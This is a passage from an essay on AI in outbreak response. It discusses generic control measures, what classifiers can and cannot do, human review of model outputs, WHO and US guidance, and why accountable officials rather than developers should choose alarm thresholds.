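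### Measures that don't need a diagnosis

Jephcott argues that officials can often contain an outbreak without knowing its cause. A new pathogen is very unlikely to spread by a route nobody has seen before, so soap, masks, ventilation and quarantine should work against it too. In her example, people knew that condoms reduced the transmission of AIDS before scientists had identified HIV. Clean water, decent housing and well-staffed clinics also reduce current infections, which makes an unusual illness easier to notice.

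If this is right, some decisions don't need a classifier. When several nurses at one hospital have died of an unexplained fever, the chance of a contagious disease is far above the 0.5% threshold for gloves and isolation, and no plausible model output would change the decision to use them.

Jephcott acknowledges some limits to this argument. She told Madad that not knowing the agent can make an outbreak harder to contain and patients harder to treat. Masks would not have helped the children with lead poisoning in Nigeria or the people who ate bromide in Angola. Malaria drugs don't treat influenza. The licensed Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, and the two antibody treatments approved in the United States target the Zaire species, so even a correct diagnosis of "Ebola disease" would not have been specific enough to choose a vaccine or treatment in Ituri.

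How well generic measures work also depends on how an illness spreads. Contreras and colleagues calculate that halving attendance at gatherings can cut infections there to a quarter, because half as many infectious people meet half as many others. This holds for a virus that spreads through the air of a whole room, but not for one that requires prolonged close contact.

Officials need some classification early on, though perhaps a simpler kind than developers usually offer. A model that distinguished between contaminated food, contact with body fluids and airborne spread would help them choose control measures days before anyone could identify the agent. It would need data on onset dates, shared meals and contacts as well as symptoms. Even with a simpler classification, it is difficult to tell these routes apart, as when investigators first mistook an outbreak in Liberia for food poisoning.

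### Guidance and responsibility

Current guidance consistently leaves decisions to people, but most of it is general. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, 2026) gives one of the more detailed proposals, for the United States. Agencies would first define the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong. They would test a model on data from past emergencies and in simulation exercises, have independent experts review it, and report its accuracy separately for different population groups. During an emergency, they would show uncertainty ranges, compare predictions with outcomes, and investigate suspected errors much as hospitals investigate harm to patients. They would also set conditions in advance for retiring a model.

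Campbell illustrates this with an imaginary state whose model underestimates hospital admissions when a more severe influenza strain appears. Epidemiologists notice within 48 hours and correct the forecasts. The example shows how review should work, but it isn't evidence that review works this way in practice. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists also reviewed a machine's suggestions, and most of them accepted incorrect ones. Campbell's epidemiologists catch the error because they compare the forecast with other data. A reviewer who sees only the model's output is much less likely to catch a mistake.

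WHO's recent publications address parts of the problem. WHO's June discussion paper (2026) examines how AI affects the evidence behind health policy, including how officials define a problem and design options. In September, WHO published recommendations for researchers, regulators, funders and others on ethics review of health research that uses AI. In *External facing*, an entry by Pujari (2026) on WHO's AI portal lists real-time outbreak detection as an allowed use and tracking individuals without their consent as a prohibited one. According to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, participants at a WHO forum in Europe named validation as one of five urgent priorities and said that health systems must sometimes delay or reject a tool.

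A health system may not be able to use a model even if it performs well in tests. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (Mitra, Sumona and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of AI for tracking infections caught in health care, which found that the models usually performed well but that few studies had examined workload, cost or effects on patients. A clinic with paper records and an unreliable internet connection may be unable to supply the data a model needs or act on its alarms.

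The rules for AI are also changing in the United States. Maryland passed a law in 2024 that requires state agencies to list and assess their high-risk AI systems, and federal agencies have their own guidance on managing AI risks. In December 2025, a presidential order set out a national framework meant to override state AI rules that the federal government considers burdensome. Campbell warns that the framework could make it harder for states to adapt safeguards to local health needs.

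Campbell's proposal leaves ultimate accountability with elected officials and public health leaders. That accountability would mean little unless they also chose the action threshold, which developers often set without saying so. A developer who programs an alarm to sound at 50% has assumed that the burden of a response is half the harm it would avert. For protective equipment in a hospital where nurses are dying, that assumption is wrong by a factor of about 100, based on the figures in the first table. Developers can estimate how often the alarm will be wrong at each threshold, but the accountable officials should decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed outbreak, because that is a political judgement.
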